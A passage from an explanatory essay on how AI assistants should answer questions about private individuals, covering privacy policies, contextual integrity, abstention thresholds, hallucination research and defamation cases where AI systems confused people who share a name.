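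OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026 that dealt with teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, and list no change on privacy. The latest version came out on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organises the guidance around underlying values, so that models can use judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. One of these values is "care", which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and to relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could help Dana, who is affected by a conversation about her, though such a broad value leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

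Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He noted that OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. He dislikes the change because it puts less weight on physical harm. For Dana the two overlap, since her address is sensitive mainly because someone might go there to hurt her. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The older privacy examples have the same weakness.

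A published rule describes only how a company intends its models to behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, along with others such as access to information, when a request could cause harm. This approach gives Claude more room for judgement than OpenAI's rule does, but makes the answer to a given question harder to predict. Anthropic's separate usage policy is firmer and forbids customers to collect or solicit private information, such as non-public contact details and health data, without permission.

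The other large developers have also mostly written rules for their customers. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's policy for its Llama models bars collecting, disclosing or inferring private or sensitive information about individuals without a legal right to do so. Microsoft forbids business customers to use its AI services for stalking. It also published its own behavioural rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin mentions. xAI's policy prohibits users from violating anyone's privacy.

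Such terms let a company close a stalker's account afterwards, but they do not specify how a model should answer when the stalker asks. xAI already had its policy when Grok gave Futurism's reporters the home addresses of private individuals.

### Is public information fair to repeat?

OpenAI's rule rejects the simpler rule, which many people find natural, that an assistant may repeat any fact that is already public. Under the simpler rule, users can predict what an assistant will tell them, and no company has to decide which published facts the public should know. The simpler rule also treats everyone alike, whereas a refusal mostly hinders people who don't know how to search for themselves.

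The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers the best-known alternative. In a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, as they expect it to, rather than on secrecy or control. If a patient tells a doctor about a miscarriage, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer would violate her privacy even though the information is true.

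Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five features: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A change in any of these can break the norms of the setting. Dana gives her friends her address on the understanding that they will use it to visit, and she gives it to the postal service so that it can deliver letters. When a chatbot takes the address from a data broker and gives it to someone who knows only her name, the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the subject and the type of information are the same.

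The two approaches often agree. If Dana's profession has a public register, both allow an assistant to confirm that she is on it, because the register exists to tell strangers who is registered. They differ on her address, which the simple rule would let the assistant share because a people-search site displays it. They also differ on the dentist who received Dana's angry email. The simple rule doesn't permit the assistant to discuss the email because it isn't public, but the other approach does, because a dentist who gets help with a reply is using the email for the purpose for which Dana sent it.

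American law partly supports Nissenbaum's view. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists wanted the FBI's record of a man's arrests and convictions. Much of it was already in public files at courthouses and police stations. The Supreme Court still held that the man had a privacy interest in the compiled record, because a single summary is far easier to find in practice than papers scattered around the country. A chatbot that searches also brings scattered facts together in a few seconds, and collecting many facts raises problems even when each is harmless.

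Contextual integrity has weaknesses. It works best where norms are settled, as in medicine, but people haven't settled the norms for asking a chatbot about a neighbour. The assistant may not know which setting it is in, since the person asking about Dana could be her landlord, her cousin or her date. Existing norms can also be bad. For a long time, many communities treated violence at home as a private family matter, which protected the violent partner.

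Nissenbaum allows that a new flow of information can be justified even if it breaks an old norm, as long as it better serves the people involved and the purposes of the setting. This is sensible, but it means a model must make a moral judgement in the middle of a reply instead of applying a factual test.

The theory helps an assistant notice problems more than it helps resolve them. The rule that anything public may be shared fails in the cases where a mistake could get someone hurt, so it is a poor default for private individuals. An assistant that checks the five features will at least consider who is asking and on what terms, which the simple rule leaves out.

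### What a refusal costs

The first reason to refuse is that Dana isn't there to make her case, while the user can explain, argue and rephrase. Wrongly answering is also a worse mistake than wrongly refusing, because Dana may have to move house, whereas a user who is refused loses some time and can look elsewhere.

But people have good reasons to ask about private individuals. A homeowner about to pay a deposit wants to know whether the builder has a licence and whether customers have sued him. A woman meeting a stranger from a dating app wants to check that he is who he says he is. Adopted people look for their birth parents, and reporters have to identify and contact people who would prefer not to hear from them. An assistant that refuses all such questions helps none of these people, and it may send them to a people-search site that shows far more than they asked for. Determined stalkers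 may be the people most willing to pay for such a site.

Much of this conflict disappears once one asks which facts each person needs. The homeowner needs to know about the builder's licence, insurance and any court judgments about his work, all of which concern his trade. The woman going on a date needs to check that the man's name, photographs and stated job fit together, and to meet him somewhere public. She doesn't need his address. If she fears violence, an official route may serve her better than a search. In England and Wales, people can ask the police whether a partner has a history of abuse, and the police check whose record it is before disclosing it. Someone looking for a lost relative can use a tracing service, such as the Salvation Army's, which finds the relative and asks whether they want contact.

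Some users still have good reason to need a private individual's contact details. A reporter with a serious allegation about someone should put it to that person before publication, and the person may have no work address. Somebody who has to serve court papers needs a real address, and a cousin with news of a dying parent may not have weeks to wait for a tracing service. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for sensitive personal data, so under its rule these users get the same refusal as everyone else. That is a loss, but the alternative is for the assistant to judge who has a good cause, and it is badly placed to do so.

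### What an assistant can infer about purpose

A user can easily lie about being someone's cousin, and OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what they will do with an answer. An assistant can still learn something from a stated purpose. Hardly anyone invents a harmful purpose, so a user who admits to one is probably telling the truth. A harmless purpose is easy to invent, and people with something to hide have the most reason to invent one. An assistant should therefore withhold facts it would otherwise give when a user states a harmful purpose, but it should not give out facts that could get someone hurt just because the user states a harmless one.

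OpenAI applies the first half of this in an example about explosives. The assistant may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but should refuse the same calculation to a user who wants help building the bomb. A user's stated purpose can also change how the assistant should answer a question about Dana. The assistant may tell anyone when the laboratory closes, because the time is on its website. But if the user adds "she's blocked me everywhere and I need to catch her as she leaves", the assistant should refuse.

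The company also tells the assistant never to ask about a user's intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse, because such a question mainly catches honest people and shows dishonest ones what to say. The assistant may still ask in order to help. In the mayor example, it invites the user to explain why they want to get in touch so that it can suggest the right office, but it keeps the personal number private whatever they answer.

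The fit between the purpose and the request is harder to fake. Someone checking a builder does not need the name of his daughter's school. A user who says they want to send Dana flowers can send them to the laboratory, and if they insist on her home, the flowers no longer fully explain the request. Earlier messages can help too. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Spec includes guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what people intend. An assistant that remembers a user describing a restraining order last week should not treat today's question about Dana's new workplace as idle curiosity. The assistant can also misread such signs, since a person Dana has blocked may be a sister who is worried about her. It can tell the sister how to ask the police to check on Dana, which does not require giving anyone an address.

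Most questions come with no explanation. For these, Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people ask for the home address of someone like Dana. Ten mean harm, and nine of those ten would find the address anyway. Refusing prevents one dangerous visit and inconveniences 990 people, most of whom could write to her at work. Refusing is the better choice if that visit might end in an assault.

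If the thousand people ask for her job title instead, answering does almost no harm, because a former partner already knows what she does. Refusing would inconvenience 990 people to prevent almost no harm.

The mix of people who ask for an address also depends on whose address it is. Fans, tourists and bored teenagers ask where film stars live. Hardly anyone asks where a dental technician lives unless they have some connection with her, and most people on good terms with her can ask her themselves. Her obscurity is therefore a reason for more caution about her address. The same caution applies to a user who claims to be Dana, because the real Dana already knows where she lives and only an impostor would need the assistant's answer. The assistant should answer the user as it would a stranger, and direct them to the developer's privacy request process if they want to see or correct what the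 company holds about them.

### Six questions about Dana

The table applies when the assistant can search and any page it uses is clearly about this Dana Ostrell. It does not cover how confident the assistant must be before stating a fact. The conviction question is the most difficult, because a record of violence could matter a great deal to someone about to meet her, while a theft at nineteen probably would not. The assistant also must not imply that a search with no results means she has a clean record.

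| The user asks | What decides it | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is Dana Ostrell?" | No public role and no stated purpose, but her employer publishes her job | Give her job and laboratory, with the staff page as the source, and stop there |
| "Is Dana Ostrell a registered dental technician? She's applied to work for me." | The fact concerns her trade, and a register exists to answer this question | Give the register entry, or explain how to check it |
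| "What's Dana's home address? I'm her cousin." | The address could put her in danger, and anyone can claim to be a cousin | Decline, then offer to help write to her at work or find a tracing service |
| "Does Dana have a criminal record? We have a date on Friday." | Sensitive, but safety is a good reason to ask | Mention only a serious, relevant conviction from a reliable source; otherwise say that a search cannot establish whether she has a record, and suggest official checks and a public meeting place |
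| "Is Dana pregnant? I'm deciding whether to hire her." | Health information, wanted for a purpose that is unlawful in many countries | Decline to look or guess, and explain that pregnancy should play no part in the decision |
| "Dana blocked me. What time does she leave work?" | The laboratory's hours are public, but the user wants to intercept her | Decline, including the opening hours, and suggest respecting the block |

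## Answering from memory: when to say "I don't know"

An assistant may tell anyone that Dana Ostrell is a dental technician, provided it is true. When it answers from memory, it has no page to check, so it needs a rule for how sure it must be to answer rather than say "I don't know".

### How sure the assistant must be

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average, so answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

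The penalty k is the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong answer, and it depends on what the assistant is claiming.

| Claim about Dana | What an error might do | k | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her job title | Mild confusion, which the user will probably clear up | 1 | 50% |
| Her employer | A complaint goes to strangers, or Dana seems to have lied on an application | 9 | 90% |
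| A criminal conviction | She loses a flat or a job and never learns why | 199 | 99.5% |

Suppose the assistant answers questions about 100 people like Dana and is 60 per cent sure each time. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, which scores plus 20 points if the questions are about job titles but minus 300 if they are about employers.

The values of k are judgements that nobody has measured, but the conclusion about convictions doesn't depend much on them. Reducing k from 199 to 99 lowers the threshold only from 99.5 to 99 per cent, and a model's memory of a private individual will hardly ever be that reliable. In Staufer and Morehouse's test, GPT-4o's guesses at ordinary people's occupations fell far short of even the 50 per cent threshold.

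A short biography is more likely to contain a mistake than any single claim in it. Suppose a reply gives Dana's job, employer, training college, year of birth and home town, and the assistant is 95 per cent sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five claims are right is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole reply, the assistant would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each claim.

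In practice, errors are often linked. If all five details come from one staff list, they may all be right or all belong to another Dana Ostrell. This raises the chance of a flawless biography above 77 per cent, but it also means that a biography with errors is wrong throughout.

The assistant should therefore test its confidence in each claim against the threshold for that claim and leave out those that fail, instead of deciding once whether it "knows" Dana. If it is 95 per cent confident of each claim, it could give her job and employer but not a criminal conviction. Leaving out doubtful claims also protects her because true details make a false one beside them more convincing.

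### Why models guess instead

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right raises a model's expected score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still make things up despite years of work to stop them. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

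*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same complaint about four other well-known tests and describes a further problem when developers also train a model on test questions. If training rewards the model only for giving the right number on a maths problem, it favours giving a number over declining, and the habit can spread to tasks where the model should decline.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point (k = 1), it scores about minus 56 points per hundred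 questions and GPT-5-mini about minus 5.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that it would not be penalised for errors, it answered almost everything. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct. It had been right to abstain on most of those questions, but ordinary marking would have penalised it for doing so.

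Guessing begins before any of these tests, in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can't work out one person's birthday from everyone else's, the way it can learn spelling from millions of other sentences. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like these, a model's error rate after the first stage will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

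The proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect the next bird to be a new species fairly often. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many more probably never appear, and the model can only guess those. Details about private individuals usually appear in print only once, on a staff list or an obituary page, or not at all.

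The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Later training can break that match, so the theorem does not show that models must make things up. In the paper's example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes anything up.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. (The 2025 version mistakenly pairs a 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2. The formula and the version in *Nature* both give 3.) They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten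 them. An assistant therefore can't simply compare a model's own confidence with the thresholds for Dana. Someone first has to check how often the model is right when it is "90 per cent sure".

The researchers also tested a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This cut Gemini's accuracy on the ordinary test from 71 to 61 per cent, but with k at 1 it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who reports only accuracy would reject the precaution. The precaution would protect Dana from guesses that change each time, but not from an error the model repeats.

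Other work applies the penalty without waiting for the tests to change. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs in the instructions of a model already in use, which a business could do without retraining the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. For personal data, Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily than other mistakes, which amounts to a larger k.

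Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, dispute this diagnosis and blame the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They argue that it only continues patterns in text and has no internal sign of what it does and doesn't know, so no scoring scheme can teach it when to abstain. They prefer an external checker that compares each claim with a store of verified facts and blocks whatever it can't confirm. In their experiments, the checker prevented every false answer.

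Such a checker would work fairly well for Dana. Its store of verified facts probably wouldn't cover her, so the assistant would always say it doesn't know, which is usually the right reply from memory. But the argument that a model can have no internal sign of its own ignorance conflicts with what researchers have found by examining the inner workings of models.

### When a name looks familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known to a model if it got at least two facts about the subject right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features,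 to see which features were active for each group.

Across all four kinds of subject, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". "Unknown" features also responded more often to the titles of 283 songs released after the models were trained.

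The researchers then changed the features to see whether this affected the reply. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it abstained on nearly all of 100 questions, and they could make it abstain even about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player about whom it would normally abstain. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by interfering with the components that fetch facts about the name.

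The circuit Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku works similarly, making the model decline unless it recognises the name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a longer 2025 paper by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example of how it fails. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered because it recognised his name, but it gave a famous paper that he did not write.

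Neither study tested private individuals. Ferrando and colleagues also left out subjects about which a model got only one fact right, and those are probably the most like Dana. A common name might seem familiar because many people share it. However, the model's normal reply about Wilson Brown suggests that two ordinary names together don't always have this effect.

Even if a model could perfectly detect whether a name was familiar, that would not be enough, because the thresholds apply to individual facts. A model may have learned Dana's job from a conference programme that didn't mention her employer, so it could recognise her name without having learned where she works.

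In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten small open models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention. This comparison separated the two kinds of question much better than chance, so the models contained information about what they couldn't answer. Yet on average they leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11 to 41 per cent.

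The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 per cent. Components that promote answering act early, while those that promote abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small added program that read these components chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

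This is good evidence against the claim that models have no sign of their own ignorance, and it suggests that developers could make better use of that sign. But the sign is still rough, since the comparison correctly ranks a random pair of answerable and unanswerable questions about 81 per cent of the time. That might help an assistant decide whether to state someone's job title, but nobody should rely on it to say that someone has a criminal conviction.

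### Hedging

An assistant that isn't sure enough to state something often shouldn't say it with a "may" or a "possibly" either. Hedging justifies answering at lower confidence only if it reduces the harm of a wrong answer by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a right one. Suppose a hedge halves both, so that under the scoring rule a right answer scores half a point and a wrong one loses k/2. The confidence threshold for answering is still k/(1 + k).

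A hedged answer may well be useful when the question is about someone's job title. Suppose a dentist wants to know who made a crown, and the assistant replies, "I think Dana Ostrell is a dental technician, but I'm not certain. The laboratory could confirm it." The dentist then has a useful lead, knows which claim is doubtful, and can easily check it. An assistant can also be less specific, saying that Dana seems to work in dentistry without naming an employer.

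A hedge protects someone much less when the claim is about a criminal conviction. A landlord with five applicants can reject Dana over a slight doubt, so "Dana Ostrell may have been convicted of fraud" can lose her the flat as surely as "was convicted" would. The landlord also has no quick way to check the claim, and may assume that the assistant had some reason to mention fraud.

Experiments suggest that readers take some notice of hedges. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers opened with first-person doubt, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers, and impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been chance. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models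 Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how accurate a model's usual explanations were, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the explanations were no more accurate. Wording that matched the model's real confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

Accusations may be harder to soften with hedges. *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, a 1981 study of newspaper headlines by Wegner and colleagues, found that readers thought worse of a person even when the headline was only a question about whether that person was linked to wrongdoing. The two recent experiments used factual questions, where a reader who doubts an answer can pick another, but a landlord who doubts an accusation still remembers it. None of the three studies measured how much a chatbot's "may have been convicted" harms a private individual, so the size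 of the harm is unknown.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave only wrong answers would be perfectly calibrated if it marked each one "0 per cent confident". They add that it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who ignore warnings of low confidence. If an assistant listed crimes and said that Dana probably didn't commit them, it would be honest about its uncertainty, but she would still be much better off without the list.

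An assistant should hedge only claims that would do little harm if false and that the user can check. If it remembers an accusation but is less confident than an accusation requires, it should leave the accusation out.

### Guessing traits from a name

Users also ask the assistant to infer things from a name, such as whether Dana Ostrell is Jewish, where her family comes from, or whether she might be gay. The assistant should not guess anybody's religion, ethnicity, health or sexuality from their name, however confident it is.

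Confidence matters less here because the scoring rule assumes that a right answer does some good. Suppose 80 per cent of people with Dana's surname share a religion. At k = 1, the rule would allow the guess. But a landlord or employer who wants to know Dana's religion usually has no proper use for the answer, and a correct guess may hurt her more than a wrong one. If a right answer does no good, guessing can't score above zero on average, so no level of confidence justifies it.

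The 80 per cent is also a figure for everyone with the surname, not for Dana herself. She may have taken the name by marriage or adoption, or left her family's religion. A name is almost no evidence of a person's health or sexuality, so the model would have little except stereotypes to base an answer on.

In Europe, the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive information also covers details that someone could work out indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a company can't defend a guess about someone's religion by showing that it was wrong.

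An assistant can still discuss names themselves. It can say that Kowalski is a common Polish surname, but it shouldn't conclude from this that a particular Kowalski is Polish or Catholic. It can help someone pronounce a colleague's name or trace the history of their own. It should stop if the user says that a name's origin will be used to decide who gets a flat. A first name like Dana doesn't establish a person's sex either, so an assistant that knows nothing else about the person can avoid "he" and "she".

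### How to say "I don't know"

A badly worded "I don't know" can also do harm. The replies below assume that the assistant has no reliable information about Dana and has not searched.

| The user asks | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is Dana Ostrell?" | "Dana Ostrell is a ceramic artist, born in 1974." This is invented. | "I don't have reliable information about anyone called Dana Ostrell. I can search if you tell me where you came across the name." |
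| "Where does Dana Ostrell work?" | "She may work at a dental clinic in Leeds." The hedge covers a guess. | "I don't know where she works." |
| "Has Dana Ostrell ever been convicted of anything?" | "I'm not able to discuss Dana Ostrell's criminal history." This suggests that she has one. | "I don't have reliable information about anyone of that name, so I can't tell you either way. That's true of most people." |
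| "Does Dana Ostrell have a clean record?" | "Yes, I have no record of any convictions." This treats ignorance as clearance. | "I don't know. I haven't checked any records, and my not knowing of a conviction doesn't mean there isn't one." |
| "Is Dana Ostrell Muslim?" | "The name suggests she probably isn't." | "I can't tell someone's religion from their name, and I wouldn't want to guess." |

The better replies say what information the assistant lacks and nothing about what Dana may have done. A user who has seen chatbots discuss celebrities at length may find silence about Dana suspicious, so the reply about convictions also says that this lack of information is normal.

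An assistant's wording has to be the same whether or not the person has a conviction. If it says "I don't know" about people without convictions and "I can't discuss that" about people with them, users will soon learn that the second reply means there is a conviction. Intelligence agencies have the same problem when they "neither confirm nor deny" a report, and the phrase only works if they also use it when they have nothing to hide.

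The assistant must also not say "I don't know" when it does know. If it has good reason to believe that it has Dana's home address, it should say that it doesn't give out private individuals' home addresses. It should give the same answer to everyone who asks for a private individual's home address, whether or not it has the address.

Sometimes the assistant should ask a question instead of abstaining. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) distinguishes cases where the system should ask for a missing detail that the user could supply from cases where it should abstain because no further detail would help. If the assistant has reliable information about two people called Dana Ostrell, it can ask which one the user means. If it has none about either, asking "Which Dana Ostrell do you mean?" wrongly suggests that it has information about more than one.

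Details from the user don't improve the assistant's memory. If the user replies "the dental technician from Leeds", that may make it easier for the assistant to write a fluent paragraph about a dental technician from Leeds, but everything it adds may still be invented. The assistant should either search or say again that it doesn't know.

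## Telling apart people who share a name or a news story

If the assistant does search for the dental technician from Leeds, it may confuse her with another Dana Ostrell, whose drink-driving conviction a newspaper reported. It may also find a news story about the right person but confuse her role with someone else's, describing a witness or a reporter as the criminal. In either case, the assistant may say Dana has a conviction she doesn't have. Checking which Dana Ostrell a page is about can catch the first mistake but not the second.

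### One name, two people

Jeffery Battle is an aerospace educator. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* identifies a second man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted of seditious conspiracy. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, produced a summary that treated them as one person. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes the summary, which introduces "The Aerospace Professor" and continues, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each part was true of one of the men, and the "however" probably made the summary more convincing, because it reads as if a writer had noticed the odd contrast and checked it.

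Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023, without a lawyer. In October 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), ordered him to take his claims to arbitration and paused the lawsuit. He had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and the company's terms require disputes about its services, including Bing and Copilot, to go to a private arbitrator. According to Microsoft, he clicked to accept the latest version in October 2023, three months after he sued. The terms covered his complaint even though it was about what a search for his name produced. The arbitrator's decision, if there has been one, does not seem to be public.

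A Google AI Overview may have mixed up Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, with a man who shared only his last name. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax, cancelled MacIsaac's concert in December 2025 because of the overview. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, it falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac says the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Google has not publicly confirmed this. Its Canadian spokesperson told Global News only that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context".

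The First Nation apologised publicly, but MacIsaac said he was afraid for his safety when he next went on stage. In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. He ended the lawsuit on 29 July without giving a reason, as Ridder (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. No court tested his claims. It isn't clear whether Google apologised. MacIsaac said in December 2025 that it had, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), but he said in his lawsuit that it had not.

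### The right story, the wrong role

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who reports on court cases. Magnussen and Böhme recount that in August 2024, Bing Copilot wrongly attributed to him crimes he had reported on. It described him as a 54-year-old who had confessed to child abuse, a con man who defrauded widows, and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. It also gave his phone number and home address, and called it unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family.

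The cause was probably Bernklau's byline, which appears on years of articles about crimes. German newspapers usually withhold a defendant's surname, so his may have been the only full name in many of them. A model that has learned which words occur together can link the name to the crime without distinguishing who did what. Prosecutors in Tübingen reportedly declined to bring a criminal case because no human had made the statements, and Microsoft responded by blocking his name altogether.

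Whistleblowers face a similar risk, because news reports mention them in the same paragraphs as the wrongdoing they exposed. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had reported bribes that companies linked to Australia's central bank paid to win contracts for printing banknotes. Prosecutors never charged him. In 2023 he learned that ChatGPT had described him as guilty in the case and sentenced to prison. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI that March, threatening what might have been the first defamation case over ChatGPT, but he had dropped the plan by early 2024 without filing.

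James Keene's libel case over Google's AI Overviews is still going on. Keene pleaded guilty to a drugs conspiracy in 1997 and later earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir about it became the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) sets out four AI Overviews that Keene says Google displayed in May and June 2025, in response to the searches "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Three of them described him as serving life without parole. One of those three gave his crime as the murders of three women, and another placed him in Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence in a federal prison in Butner, so Google's AI probably attributed Hall's sentence to Keene.

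On 14 September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed Keene's claim to proceed over those three overviews, but not over the fourth, which mentioned only a drug trafficking conviction and was much closer to the truth. Google argued that users could check the Wikipedia page that each overview cited, which contained none of the false statements. The judge answered that a citation makes readers less likely to check, because the overview appears to summarise facts from the cited page. He also said the case differed from Mark Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI, because someone who types a name into Google expects facts, unlike a journalist who has chosen to use a chatbot and seen its warnings.

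Keene still has to prove his allegations. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on a small website, describes the new complaint he filed on 14 October. He alleges that false overviews continued until late September 2026, and that the life sentence in Butner reappeared in June, about a year after his first complaints. Other new examples describe him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which exaggerate his own past rather than attributing Hall's to him. The court treats him as a public figure for this controversy, so he must prove actual malice. To do so, he relies on three complaints he made to Google in 2025. He says Google apologised and blamed an AI error. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

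### True facts in a false biography

A developer can check every fact in a reply separately and still miss that it has merged two people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, demonstrated this with AmbigBio, a set of 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they retrieved five short Wikipedia passages and told a model to write a biography from them, with citations. They left labels such as "swimmer" in the page titles so that the models could tell people apart. One model still wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of an American football figure.

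An established measure called FActScore splits a text into small claims and gives the share that a reference source supports. The Hanley biography scores 100 per cent, because Wikipedia supports every claim about one Hanley or the other. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps. The evaluator first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, and then finds the real person who best fits each group. A claim counts as correct only if it is true of that person. If a text has n claims, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the numbers of correct claims in each group, then

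D-FActScore = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / n

Suppose a reply gives Dana's job, laboratory and training college, then adds the drink-driving conviction and driving ban of another Dana Ostrell. All five claims have a source, so the FActScore is 5/5, or 100 per cent. But a reader would take them to be about one woman. The dental technician fits best, and only three of the claims are true of her, so the D-FActScore is 3/5, or 60 per cent. If the reply had made clear that it was describing two women, the claims would form two groups and both scores would be 100 per cent.

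Human raters gave two open models, Llama and Tulu, D-FActScores 8 to 16 per cent below their FActScores. The version of ChatGPT in the study handled shared names much better than the four open models. All five models are now obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants make this mistake. But newer systems still make it. Google's overview about MacIsaac appeared in December 2025, and the one about the Munich publisher appeared a month later.

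D-FActScore is harder to use for private individuals because it requires a reference source that already separates people who share a name. Wikipedia does this for people with their own pages, but Dana doesn't have one. The measure also gives every claim the same weight, so a reply with nineteen correct details about Dana and one conviction that belongs to a stranger would score 95 per cent.

### How much a matching detail proves

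Suppose 200 people are called Dana Ostrell, and a newspaper has reported that one of them has a conviction. A landlord asks an AI assistant about one of the 200. If the assistant knows only her name, the chance that she is the woman in the report is 1 in 200.

Suppose the report mentions the town where the landlord's Dana lives, and 1 in 50 of the other 199 live there too. Besides the convicted woman, about four people would then match by coincidence (199 ÷ 50 = 3.98), so the chance that the landlord means the convicted woman is 1 ÷ 4.98, or about 20 per cent. If a second, unrelated detail also matches, and only 1 in 100 people share it, the expected number of coincidental matches falls to 0.04 and the chance rises to about 96 per cent.

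| What matches the report | Coincidental matches expected among the other 199 | Chance that it is the same woman |
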